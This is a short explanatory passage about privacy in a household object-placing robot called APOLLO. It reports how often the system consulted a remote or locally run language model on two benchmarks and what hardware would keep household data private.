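APOLLO's small model reduces this problem because it can run on an ordinary processor in the home. On PARSEC, however, APOLLO also consulted GPT-4, which runs on OpenAI's computers, so a robot set up the same way would send out information about 23% of the objects it had to place. On APOR, it consulted a language model for 57% of the objects, but the researchers ran that model on their own machines. To keep this information private, households would need hardware that can run a language model like that, or a robot that asks them about difficult objects instead.
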